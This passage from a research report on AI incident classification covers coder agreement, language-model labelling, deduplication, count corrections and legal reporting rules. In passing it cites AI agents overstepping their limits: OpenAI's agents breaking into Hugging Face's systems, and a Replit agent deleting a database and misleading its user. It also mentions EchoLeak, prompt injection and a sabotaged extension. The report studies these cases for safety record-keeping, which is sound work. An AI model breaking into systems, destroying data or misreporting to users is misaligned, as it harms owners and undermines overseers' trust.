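| Biased screening model | Yes | None |
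| Replit deletion | Yes | None |
| EchoLeak | Yes, with the harm marked as only possible | One |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | One for Hugging Face, and others for the systems the agents broke into on the way |

This arrangement also works when information comes from different parties at different times. Hugging Face's security team could have published an attack record on 16 July, and OpenAI could have supplied most of the incident record later, without either having to revise the other's labels.

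Coders would need a rule for when to create an attack record. A good criterion is whether someone or something got past a technical barrier, or manipulated a system, without the owner's permission. The Hugging Face agents did, so their case would have an attack record. The Replit agent ignored an instruction but used access it already had, so its case would have only an incident record. Requiring a human attacker would work less well, because the Hugging Face case would then have no attack record and the most useful technical information about it would be lost. Requiring malicious intent would also work less well, because coders would again have to argue about the agents' motives.

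Sidhu and colleagues see no harm in using several taxonomies, provided that each answers a different question. The AI Incident Database already hosts several, including CSET's and MIT's, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Two linked schemes could also be applied incompletely, leaving many incidents without the attack record they should have. They are still better for pooling, because a missing record is easier to notice than an accident filed under "denial of service". Each incident record would need a required field showing whether an attack record exists, is still to be written or does not apply.

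## How often coders agree

Linked incident and attack records can describe nearly every case discussed so far, but a shared dataset also needs coders working independently to fill them in the same way. No one has measured this agreement for Hansman and Hunt's axes, but since 2025 several teams have coded the same AI incidents or attacks twice using their own schemes. Their categories are similar to those of a multi-axis scheme and cover the cause of a failure, the attacker's technique, and the type and severity of harm.

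### Causes, techniques and harms

One of the highest scores comes from Microsoft. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorts 156 serious failures of a service that runs AI models by root cause: infrastructure, model configuration, operations or the inference engine, which is the software that executes the model. Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each. When the team recoded a sample of 31 incidents, the new labels matched the old ones with a kappa of 0.89. The sample is small, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.75 to 1.00.

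These coders had unusually good material, including system logs and the engineers' own post-mortems. When a failure had several causes, their rule was to choose the one that appears earliest in the incident summary. Coders can apply that rule without debating which cause mattered most, but the label then depends partly on how someone wrote the summary.

Coders who rely on public reports tend to agree less. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD's monitor. They compared two coders' independent labels on a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73 for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the failure most directly implicated in it.

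The coders also flagged cases in which they could not confirm from the reports that harm had fully occurred but a serious outcome was plausible. Kappa for this yes-or-no flag was only 0.58. The realised-harm field proposed earlier is very similar, so coders may find it harder to fill in than its few options suggest.

Coders disagreed about the type of failure most often when choosing between improper and malicious use, and between violating the norms of a setting and failing to comply with governance rules. For example, if a school gives pupils a chatbot designed for adults, a coder could argue for either of the last two. "Contextual norms violation" is the largest failure category in the collection, with 398 incidents, so disagreements between these two could noticeably change the totals.

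Agreement also varies between fields that the same people code. Truong-Le and colleagues, whose coders reached a kappa of 0.75 on eight classes of attack, had them label safeguards and evidence as well:

| Field | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Class of attack | 79% | 0.75 |
| Part of the system at which a safeguard acts | 41% | 0.37 |
| Whether evidence was present | 89% | 0.28 |

Evidence has the highest raw agreement of any field but the lowest kappa. Nearly all the answers about evidence were the same, so coders would have agreed on roughly 84 per cent of cases by chance, as calculated from raw agreement and kappa. Chance agreement on safeguards was only about 6 per cent. Both fields are less dependable than the class of attack.

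The agreement that raters reach in software security is a more realistic benchmark than perfect agreement. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), raters examined cases from agent systems in which software had passed its tests but might still have a security failure. Kappa was 0.63 for whether the failure was real and 0.66 for its category. One category, "missing mitigation", meant that a required security control was entirely absent. It is close to the missing-safeguard field suggested earlier for the vulnerability axis.

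Whether 0.66 is good enough depends on the convention. On a widely used scale, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement. Under Krippendorff's stricter convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about types of failure as provisional.

Coders can agree well even when the list of categories is long. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) sorted responses to AI incidents into 32 types, such as an investigation, a lawsuit or the withdrawal of a feature. Two annotators separately labelled 300 records, choosing up to five types for each. Their pooled kappa was 0.76, with each type treated as a yes-or-no question. Agreement on some types was poor, and the lowest kappa was 0.17, for measures against conflicts of interest.

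### Severity and legal risk

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested MIT's language-model classifier for the AI Incident Database on ten incidents, one from each of seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research first classified the incidents separately, reading only the original reports and following the same instructions as the model.

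Two of the five taxonomies the reviewers used have ordered categories. One is the EU AI Act's risk level, which has four tiers from minimal to unacceptable. The other is severity of harm, which the reviewers rated for ten kinds of harm in every incident. MIT measured agreement on both with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a three-step disagreement nine times as much as a one-step disagreement.

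The reviewers' agreement was 0.56 on risk level and 0.31 on severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on severity was this low even though the measure counts near misses as partial agreement.

Ten incidents give only a rough estimate of agreement. When a taxonomy assigns one label per incident, changing a single label moves the percentage of exact matches by ten points. The severity score uses 100 ratings, but one vague report can affect ten of them. Most incidents cause no harm in most categories (a biased hiring tool does not damage the environment, for example), and this uneven mix of ratings may also have lowered the severity score.

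Still, other evidence suggests that severity is hard to judge. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) reports that in spot-checks of an early version of the same tool, its severity rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20 per cent of incidents. Some ratings differed by much more, which Mylius partly attributes to sparse or inconsistent reports. Differences were more common for qualitative kinds of harm than for quantitative ones. This supports storing the facts behind a severity score as well as the score.

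### What raises agreement

Reducing the number of categories is the obvious way to make coders agree more often. The results so far suggest that it is not enough:

| What coders decided | Options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether serious harm was plausible but unconfirmed (Jiao and colleagues) | 2 | 0.58 |
| Whether a security failure was real, partly real or a false alarm (*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*) | 3 | 0.63 |
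| EU risk level (MIT) | 4 | 0.56, weighted |
| Root cause of a service failure (Ranganathan and colleagues) | 4 | 0.89 |
| Class of attack (Truong-Le and colleagues) | 8 | 0.75 |
| Response to an incident (Popchanovska and colleagues) | 32 | 0.76, pooled |

These scores come from different material and slightly different measures, so small gaps between them mean little. But the three questions with the lowest scores have four options or fewer. They require coders to judge plausibility, reality and legal risk. Coders can often agree about a lawsuit or an investigation, even when it is one of 32 options, because they only have to check whether the report mentions it.

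Reports also leave out facts that coders need for fields other than severity. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of harm to an individual child in 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4 per cent) because the reports did not support one. Letting coders choose "unknown" prevents guesses, but they can also disagree about when to use it. If two organisations code the same attack from different reports, one may know the root cause when the other does not. An agreement study in which both coders read the same documents would not detect this problem.

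In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), an outside engineer sorted 20 incidents into six classes and matched the author's label every time, for a kappa of 1.00. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. They fitted both the hallucination class, which describes the mechanism, and the legal liability class, which describes the consequence. Both people chose legal liability, although the engineer had received definitions but no examples. Another pair of coders might have split on these cases, and a written rule would make the choice depend less on who was coding.

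A perfect score on 20 cases is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two coders who agreed on 86 per cent of cases in the long run would still match on all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. The engineer had also written one of the works that the study cites, so was not a complete outsider.

Popchanovska and colleagues wrote detailed rules for overlapping categories while building their taxonomy, but left them out of the instructions for the annotators and the language model. Under one rule, a temporary shutdown followed by restoration of the service gets two labels, one for the restriction and one for the recovery. Their kappa of 0.76 therefore measures agreement without the rules, and adding them might well have raised it.

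Training coders on a pilot round lets them find where they interpret definitions differently before they label the whole collection. The Microsoft team ran a pilot round, and the raters in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* used their disagreements to clarify rules and redraw categories.

Training can also create habits that outsiders do not share. After months of discussion, one team may always treat a copied email as indirect prompt injection, while another treats it as direct. Each team will have high internal agreement, but their combined records will be inconsistent. Most of the studies above measured agreement within one team, and Kumar and colleagues do not report an agreement figure for their registry. Organisations that want to pool records would have to exchange a sample of cases and code it separately.

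### Matching on every axis

A multi-axis record gives coders several chances to disagree. Suppose two coders agree on 80 per cent of cases on each of Hansman and Hunt's four axes. If a disagreement on one axis makes a disagreement on another neither more nor less likely, the share of records that match on all four is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

They would therefore give identical labels to 41 per cent of the records. The figure could be higher or lower if disagreements are not independent. In a set of 100 records, the coders disagree on 20 vectors, 20 targets, 20 vulnerabilities and 20 effects:

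| Where the disagreements fall | Records that match on all four axes |
|---|---|
| All in the same 20 records | 80 |
| Independently of one another | 41 |
| Never more than one in a record | 20 |

Each added field makes two coders less likely to produce identical records. If they agreed 80 per cent of the time on each of ten independent fields, their records would be identical only 11 per cent of the time. To match on 80 per cent of whole records, they would need about 95 per cent agreement on each of four fields, or 98 per cent on each of ten.

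Disagreements tend to cluster in the same records. A confusing report can lead coders to different answers on several axes, and a coder who misses that an attack took place will leave the whole attack record blank. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators made 9,600 yes-or-no decisions (300 records times 32 types) and disagreed on 486, or about 5 per cent. If those disagreements had been independent, the annotators would have chosen identical sets of labels for about 19 per cent of records. Because the disagreements clustered, they did so for 27 per cent. They still disagreed on at least one label in nearly three quarters of the records, despite a pooled kappa of 0.76.

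A kappa for a combination of fields can also be misleading. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, kappa was higher for the verdict and category together (0.71) than for either alone. If a combined label matches only when both parts match, raw agreement on it cannot be higher than on either part. But coders are less likely to match on both parts by chance, so kappa can be higher. A direct count is a better measure of how many whole records match.

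Coders also have to identify the same cases before they can agree on a label. In the study by Truong-Le and colleagues, the two coders both found, and put in the same class, only 34 per cent of the cases that either had listed.

Many uses of a dataset require coders to agree on only some of the labels in each record. A count of attacks by vector requires agreement only on the vector, so unreliable severity labels do not affect it. A count of prompt injections that reached an assistant by email and leaked personal data depends on at least three labels. If coders agree on each label 80 per cent of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three in 51 per cent of cases. Pooled data will therefore be most reliable for simple totals and least reliable for the detailed combinations that make a multi-axis taxonomy attractive.

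### How well language models sort attacks

Human coders cannot keep up with collections of thousands of records, so several projects use language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) report one of the largest tests of this approach. They lead the OWASP project that produced the list of ten risks applied to EchoLeak above, and they wanted to compare practitioners' ranking of such risks with recorded incidents.

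Their corpus had 6,639 labelled records, of which 6,297 came from software vulnerability databases, including CVE, and 342 came from AIAAIC, a public collection of controversies involving AI. Three language models independently placed each record in one of 20 risk categories or marked it as out of scope. People then checked a sample to estimate precision, the share of records placed in a category that belong there.

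Precision was 93 per cent for prompt injection and for supply-chain risks, but much lower for some other categories:

| Category | Precision | Source of confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-modal safety bypass (getting round safeguards through images, video or audio) | 44% | Overlaps with misinformation and deliberate abuse |
| Hidden context exposure (leaking a system prompt, for example) | 31% | Often occurs together with prompt injection |
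| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the numerical indexes used to search documents) | 13% | Resembles data and model poisoning |

The mistakes follow a pattern that a multi-axis scheme could partly correct. Prompt injection is a technique, while exposing a system prompt is an effect. A deepfake video made to spread political lies can fit all three overlapping categories: misinformation for its content, abuse for its purpose, and cross-modal bypass for its technique. Separate axes could record all of this, although the precision of each would still need measuring.

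A low error rate on a common category can also fill a rare one with misfiled records. Suppose a collection contains 10 attacks on document indexes and 1,000 poisoning incidents. A model that finds all 10 index attacks but misfiles 5 per cent of the poisoning incidents as index attacks will put 60 records in the rare category, and only 17 per cent of them will belong there. Its accuracy across both groups would still be 95 per cent.

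About 38 per cent of the 1,200 records in Lambros and Wilson's human-checked answer key belonged in none of the 20 categories. A baseline classifier that they used for their incident ranking never assigned the label "out of scope". A newer model identified about half of the out-of-scope records. Agreement studies that include only cases known to fit the taxonomy would miss this kind of error.

A smaller comparison more closely resembled pooling. Another OWASP group had independently assembled 46 incidents involving AI agents. When Lambros and Wilson classified these under the same taxonomy, they reproduced only 26 per cent of the group's labels. The result does not show whether the models or the other group made more mistakes, and the sample is small. But it suggests that sharing category names does little to ensure that groups label incidents the same way.

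Lambros and Wilson also report a kappa of 0.20, but it measures agreement between two rankings of risks, not between coders. One ranking comes from a survey of practitioners and the other from incident counts. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, for example, while it ranked twelfth in the corrected incident data. The rankings could differ this much even if coders agreed perfectly, since practitioners may worry about attacks that rarely reach public databases.

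Category totals can be roughly right even when many records are mislabelled. Lambros and Wilson used the measured error rates to correct the count for each category. The baseline classifier's ranking of categories by number of incidents also had a correlation of 0.92 with the answer key's ranking. That key was not wholly independent of the models, because the reviewer made a blind judgement, then saw the models' votes before making a final decision. Even a perfect correction of the totals would not identify which records were mislabelled, so it would not help someone looking for every attack of one type.

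### Comparing models with people

MIT tested eight language models against a consensus that its two reviewers had reached by discussion. On the causal taxonomy (entity, intent and timing), all eight agreed with the consensus more than the reviewers had agreed with each other. Several also did so on harm severity and on the seven risk domains. On EU risk level, four had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less often than chance would predict.

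The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' explanations for their risk ratings and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents that had exposed the problem, so the clarifications may not help as much on other incidents. MIT plans to set aside some human-reviewed incidents for future checks.

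*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) has the same limitation on a larger scale. Two researchers identified which work tasks were involved in 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.89. A language model scored 0.76 against their consensus, then 0.97 on the same 100 incidents after the researchers refined its instructions. Measuring how much of that improvement carries over to other incidents would require a fresh sample.

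MIT's comparison also favours the models because it checks a model's labels against the consensus but one reviewer's labels against the other's. A consensus usually contains fewer mistakes than one person's labels. Suppose two people and a model each label 80 per cent of cases correctly and seldom make the same mistake. The two people will agree on about 64 per cent of cases, while the model will agree with a correct consensus on 80 per cent. The model will appear better than the people, although all three are equally accurate.

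Popchanovska and colleagues avoided this by comparing their model with each of the two annotators separately. The pooled kappas were 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and the annotators, and 0.76 between the annotators themselves. The model's full set of labels matched each annotator's exactly for about half the records, while the annotators matched each other exactly for 27 per cent.

That is good evidence that a model can apply the 32 types as consistently as people can. But the annotators read lists of responses that a model had extracted from news articles, so their agreement does not test the extraction. If a company's promise was listed as a completed action, the model and both annotators could agree on a label that the article did not support. In a separate check, another model judged 87 per cent of 375 extracted statements faithful to their source.

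Language models, like people, also code some axes less reliably than others. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), language models coded chatbots' answers to messages about coercive control, and panels of human coders checked 542 of them. The models' agreement with the human consensus was 0.91 for the overall quality of the answer but 0.65 for whether it countered the user's self-blame. These were short chatbot answers, not incident reports, but the result is another reason to measure agreement separately for each axis.

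Users of a dataset need those separate figures too. MIT's *incident timeline* reports that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. On severity, the experts in the pilot agreed with a kappa of only 0.31. A classifier can therefore match the experts' level of agreement and still assign severity scores that another careful coder would often change.

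Some projects also test whether a model repeats its own answers. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94 per cent across the five taxonomies, though it was not the best model on every taxonomy. Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69 per cent, yet it was among the three models that most clearly exceeded the human level of agreement on harm severity.

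Low consistency limits accuracy, since at most one of several different answers can be right. But a model can be consistent and still wrong. One that labelled every system "minimal risk" would be perfectly consistent, and one that read only the Replit agent's statement about recovery could wrongly record the data loss as permanent on every run. Agreement among different models is somewhat better evidence of accuracy, but they may have learned the same misconceptions or be reading the same faulty report.

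## Combining records from different collections

Two organisations can label every case identically and still get wrong totals when they combine their records. Both may have recorded the same attack, which would then be counted twice. One may count a campaign as a single case while the other counts every victim, and a blank field may mean "no" in one collection and "unknown" in the other. Better categories don't solve these problems, which come from how each organisation builds its records.

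### What counts as one record

Every collection needs a counting unit, a rule for what makes one record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues, writing from their experience with the AI Incident Database (AIID), point out that an editor could count this as one incident or as one for each family.

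Counting cases of harm instead of records can greatly change a trend. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. AIID had two matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. When a language model estimated how many cases of harm those records described, the total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Six of the 2025 records concerned individuals and three described safety tests, but the other three each summarised many cases.

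Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record in the Agent Incident Registry. They give a vulnerability and its later exploitation separate records only if the exploitation has its own source and raises its own question of realised harm. EchoLeak therefore has one record, but a documented case of criminals using the same flaw against a real company would get a second.

A combined dataset can also contain the same event more than once. Popchanovska and colleagues combined 1,200 records from AIID, 1,478 from the AIAAIC repository and 7,027 from the OECD's monitor. They used one news article per incident within each collection but did not remove duplicates between collections, so an event listed in all three counts three times. The most widely reported events are probably repeated most often.

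Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, pooled the same three collections and did merge the duplicates. They joined records that shared an AIID number or a news article. They then grouped records that had similar titles and summaries and were dated within 45 days of each other, and used a language model to decide which described the same event. They told the model to keep records separate when in doubt, because they preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong merge. This produced 9,001 incidents, probably still including some duplicates.

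Merging is much easier if records have stable identifiers. Kumar and colleagues never reassign a record's number. When they merge two records, the old number becomes an alias for the new one, so a researcher who cited the old number can still find the event. A pooled record should also keep the numbers that other collections gave the event, including any CVE number, so that the next merge doesn't depend on comparing titles.

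### The Agent Incident Registry in detail

The registry is a useful example because one team controlled every step and documented what it could not establish. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every proposed match between candidates. Merging removed 115 duplicates, about one in five, and left 487 records. The team kept the link between each candidate and its final record so others can check the merges.

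Of the registry's four causal roles, described earlier, "agent acted" accounts for 380 of the 487 records. A separate field shows how the event became public:

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
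| All records | 487 | 184 |

Overall, 38 per cent of the records involve realised harm, but that share depends mostly on the mix of sources. If the team had found another 200 demonstrations that harmed nobody, the share would have dropped to 27 per cent, even though agents would have been no safer. The share is high among failures with no adversary, but this does not show that accidents do more damage than attacks, because accidents that harm nobody seldom become public.

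A single source can also change the measured share of harm. Of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 81 (24 per cent) involved realised harm. One independent research website supplied 75 of these records, none of which involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share to 31 per cent. Two organisations that apply the same definitions but follow different websites could therefore report quite different shares of harm.

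The sources for 390 of the 487 records contain nothing about whether a safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues marked these as unknown and left the field out of their statistics. Someone who imported the unknowns as "no" would conclude that 80 per cent of the systems had no working safeguard. Using only the other 97 records would not be much better, because people rarely report a safeguard that worked.

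Another 113 records have "other" as their attack-vector family. A codebook should reserve "other" for cases where the route is known but fits no category, and use "unknown" when the source doesn't identify the route. A later revision of the taxonomy can then sort the records marked "other", while those marked "unknown" need new evidence.

One curator made or settled the original labels, and a second person who could see those labels reviewed all 487 records. Such a review is a good way to find omissions and inconsistencies, but it can't measure agreement, because the second person's judgements were not independent.

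The team also works for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and discloses this as a conflict of interest relevant to both collecting and coding the records. A catalogue full of alarming cases could help sell such products. The team planned a corrections process independent of the company, but it was not running when they froze the data on 5 September 2026. Outsiders can at least check each record against its source.

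### Evidence, dates and definitions

Kumar and colleagues require a word-for-word quotation to establish that each event happened, while Allmendinger and colleagues require one for every label. If the quoted words are not in the source, the label is void, and if no passage supports an answer, the coder must enter "unknown" instead of relying on general knowledge. Another organisation can then check a label without repeating the research. But a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. A quotation from the summary that mistakenly described the data loss in the Replit deletion as permanent would pass this test.

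Fields with the same name may also hold different information. AIID's record of one incident lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited its AI system as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues used the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer, so they ignored the existing labels and identified the deployers again from the news articles.

Dates have the same problem. Only 4,276 of the 9,001 pooled incidents had a date for when the harm began. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the date in the collection was a median of 117 days after the harm began, and in a quarter of cases more than 485 days after. An incident from one year can easily appear in the next year's total. A search for duplicates may also miss it if the search compares only records dated within 45 days of each other. A pooled record needs to show which kind of date it gives. It also needs to show whether the date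 is known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend for uncertain information in general.

Definitions also change, so each label should include the version of the definition the coder used. Golpayegani and colleagues had to follow seven versions of the EU AI Act between April 2021 and July 2024, and further amendments took effect in July 2026. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI developers, at first tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Its final version uses California's definition, so the label "reportable in New York" would mean different things before and after that change.

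### Correcting a count for label errors

Even a careful merge leaves wrong labels in the data. If someone has measured how often a classifier errs, a researcher can correct the total for a category:

true count = observed count × precision / recall

Recall is the share of records belonging in a category that the classifier puts there. Suppose the classifier puts 200 records in a category with a precision of 0.13, the lowest in the OWASP study by Lambros and Wilson, and a recall of 0.5. Then 200 × 0.13 = 26 of the labels are right. Those 26 are half of the records that belong in the category, so the estimated true count is 52.

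The correction matters even more when two collections use different classifiers:

| | Collection A | Collection B |
|---|---|---|
| Records labelled with the category | 200 | 52 |
| Precision | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Estimated true count | 52 | 52 |

In the raw labels, this type of attack appears almost four times as common in collection A as in the other collection. After correction, the two counts are equal, and the pooled total falls from 252 to 104.

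The estimate is only as accurate as the two error rates. Precision depends partly on how common a category is, so a figure from one collection may be wrong for another. Lambros and Wilson made all 323 of their direct precision checks on software security records and none on AIAAIC records. For 16 of their 20 categories, they also had no direct measure of recall on AIAAIC records and assumed it was about 1 per cent. In the example above, assuming 1 per cent recall would raise the estimate from 52 to 2,600. Their statistical model reflects this uncertainty in wide ranges, which are less misleading than a single corrected number.

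The formula also can't estimate how many records belong to a category that a classifier never uses, because recall for that category is zero. It estimates the number of records in a collection that belong to a category, not how many such events took place.

### Why the totals give no incident rate

A rate needs a denominator, such as the number of times people used a system. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a count of incidents mixes three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely the harm is to be reported. An invented example shows how misleading the count can be:

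| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the system | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harmful events per million uses | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful events | 200 | 400 |
| Share that reaches a collection | 10% | 15% |
| Records | 20 | 60 |

The number of records triples even though each use has become half as dangerous. Adding a second collection would increase coverage but wouldn't supply the number of uses, which companies seldom publish.

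The overlap between collections isn't a reliable way to estimate how many events are missing from all of them either. Suppose two collections each contain 100 events and have 50 in common. If they had found their events independently, each would have found about half of all events, so the total would be about 200. But collections that rely on the same newspapers will find the same famous events and miss the same obscure ones, so the true total could be much higher. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that their own duplicates don't show how many events nobody disclosed.

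Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive incident data, but outsiders can't analyse it while it stays internal. Mengesha and colleagues suggest, for now, estimating separately whether harm and use are growing, and giving no answer when the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100.

Pooled records are still useful for questions that don't need a rate, such as whether a set of tests misses a kind of failure. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that it does. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test uses a planted instruction, so none covers the kind of failure in the 92 records with no adversary.

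### What collections and laws accept

Collections can pool only the events that reach them, and each has its own threshold:

| Collection or rule | What qualifies | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Editors, from public reports and submissions |
| OECD reporting framework | Harm of the four kinds in the OECD's definition | Any organisation that adopts the framework |
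| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems |
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; some kinds of deception by a model | Developers of frontier models |
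| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting a product's security | Manufacturers |

The last of these is a security reporting channel, not an AI one. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and cover products with digital elements.

Answers to similar questions will differ because reporters give them at different times. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues explain that Article 73 allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases. Reporters using the European Commission's template therefore give only a likely cause at first and the definitive one in a final report. The OECD's framework covers causes in much more detail from the start, including overreliance,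 misuse and failures in the data or model. It also covers many kinds of affected people, while the Commission's template concentrates on users. A report on the Commission's template might not count the customer whose medical details leaked from an insurer's assistant, because that customer never used the assistant.

The Replit deletion would enter some of these channels and not others. It happened in July 2025, so the table applies the wording of the rules as if it happened now:

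| Channel | Does the deletion qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Incident Registry | Yes | An agent acted and a real user lost data |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Alleged harm to property |
| OECD definition | Yes | Harm to property |
| CVE | Probably not | The agent used access it already had |
| Article 73 | Probably not | General coding tools are not among the Act's high-risk uses |
| SB 53 | No | Nobody died or was injured, and the agent misled its user, not the model's developer |
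| Cyber Resilience Act | Probably not | Nobody exploited a vulnerability |

EchoLeak has almost the opposite pattern. It has a CVE number, but it is only a hazard under the OECD's definition because nobody suffered harm. Neither case would likely be reported to a government under the two AI laws. A researcher who compared a security catalogue with a collection of AI harms could wrongly conclude that some systems get attacked and others have accidents, when the difference comes from each collection's rules for what to include.

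People can also disagree about whether the law requires an incident to be reported. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI filed a serious incident report. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Hennis (2026) doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act required even this one. A "legally reportable" field would need to name the law and whoever made the judgement, and "reported" should be a separate field.

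Governments may not share or publish the reports they receive. Mengesha and colleagues note that EU reports go to different authorities, with no mandate to consolidate or publish them, and that California's law does not require public disclosure. In *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents second among priorities for AI security. They want dedicated, trusted systems for exchanging such reports between laboratories, industry and government.

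### One standard schema or several taxonomies

Some researchers would solve much of this by having everyone fill in the same form. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose 26 public fields, including date, location, cause, severity and eight kinds of harm. By their comparison, AIID and AIAAIC share only five of these: identifier, title, date, deployer and developer. Six, including severity and cause, are in neither. The OECD similarly intends its framework as a global benchmark across countries and sectors.

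With a common form, people collect the facts while they are still available, an advantage Daigle identified for security reports in 2001. But the comparison by Agarwal and Nene is slightly unfair to AIID, whose optional taxonomies do cover harms and causes. It also makes the five common fields look more compatible than they are, since "date" and "deployer" can mean different things in different collections.

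According to Sidhu and colleagues, AIID's creator, Sean McGregor, argued in 2021 that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. AIID therefore allows several taxonomies by storing one set of incidents and letting different groups add their own labels. Sidhu and colleagues also accept several taxonomies, but not several legal definitions. Conflicting definitions create conflicting duties, so governments must eventually reconcile them.

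This freedom has left large gaps. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents had labels from CSET's harm taxonomy and 188 had labels from GMF, the taxonomy of failure causes. A study that needed both could use at most 188 incidents. The database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) tries to prevent such gaps by favouring taxonomies whose creators have already applied them to all the relevant incidents and will keep doing so. It also calls for machine-readable categories with unique identifiers, ideally ones that people can map to other major taxonomies. Golpayegani and colleagues found that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, so few existing schemes would be easy to map.

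The two sides are closer than they appear. A schema specifies which questions to answer, while a taxonomy supplies the possible answers. Agarwal and Nene themselves propose a special taxonomy for telecommunications, energy and similar infrastructure, because a general one might miss important details. A single standard makes most sense for facts that every user needs, such as the identifier, the type of date, the sources and whether harm occurred, since competing versions of these would add little. A single standard makes less sense for severity, because agreement was poor even among trained reviewers. Under a compulsory scale, organisations' scores would look comparable but reflect different judgements.

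### Testing a crosswalk

If organisations keep their own taxonomies, they need a crosswalk, a table that translates one set of categories into another. A simple test is to translate AIID's "incident" and "issue" into the OECD's "incident" and "hazard". The obvious crosswalk pairs the two kinds of incident and treats an issue as a hazard. Paeth and colleagues even planned to harmonise AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. Four cases show where the translation fails:

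| Case | AIID | OECD definition | Does the obvious crosswalk work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a database | Incident | Incident | Yes |
| Sabotaged Amazon Q extension fails to run | Incident | Hazard | No |
| Uber's self-driving cars run red lights without hitting anyone | Incident | Hazard | No |
| EchoLeak demonstration | Issue, under AIID's rules | Hazard | Yes |

The two failures are near misses, which AIID files as incidents. Suppose a collection with AIID's rules has 100 incidents, of which 20 are near misses, and 50 issues. The correct OECD counts are 80 incidents and 70 hazards, but mapping incidents to incidents and issues to hazards gives 100 and 50. A field recording whether harm occurred would fix this by allowing the 20 near misses to be counted as hazards.

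The reverse translation is harder. The OECD's label "hazard" doesn't show whether an event came close enough to harm to be an AIID incident, so someone would have to reread the sources for all 70. Some AIID issues may have no OECD equivalent. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes issues as speculative or potential harms, and a concern about what a technology might do someday is not an event that could plausibly have led to harm. A crosswalk therefore needs to show, for each pair of categories, whether they are equivalent, one contains the other, or they only overlap.

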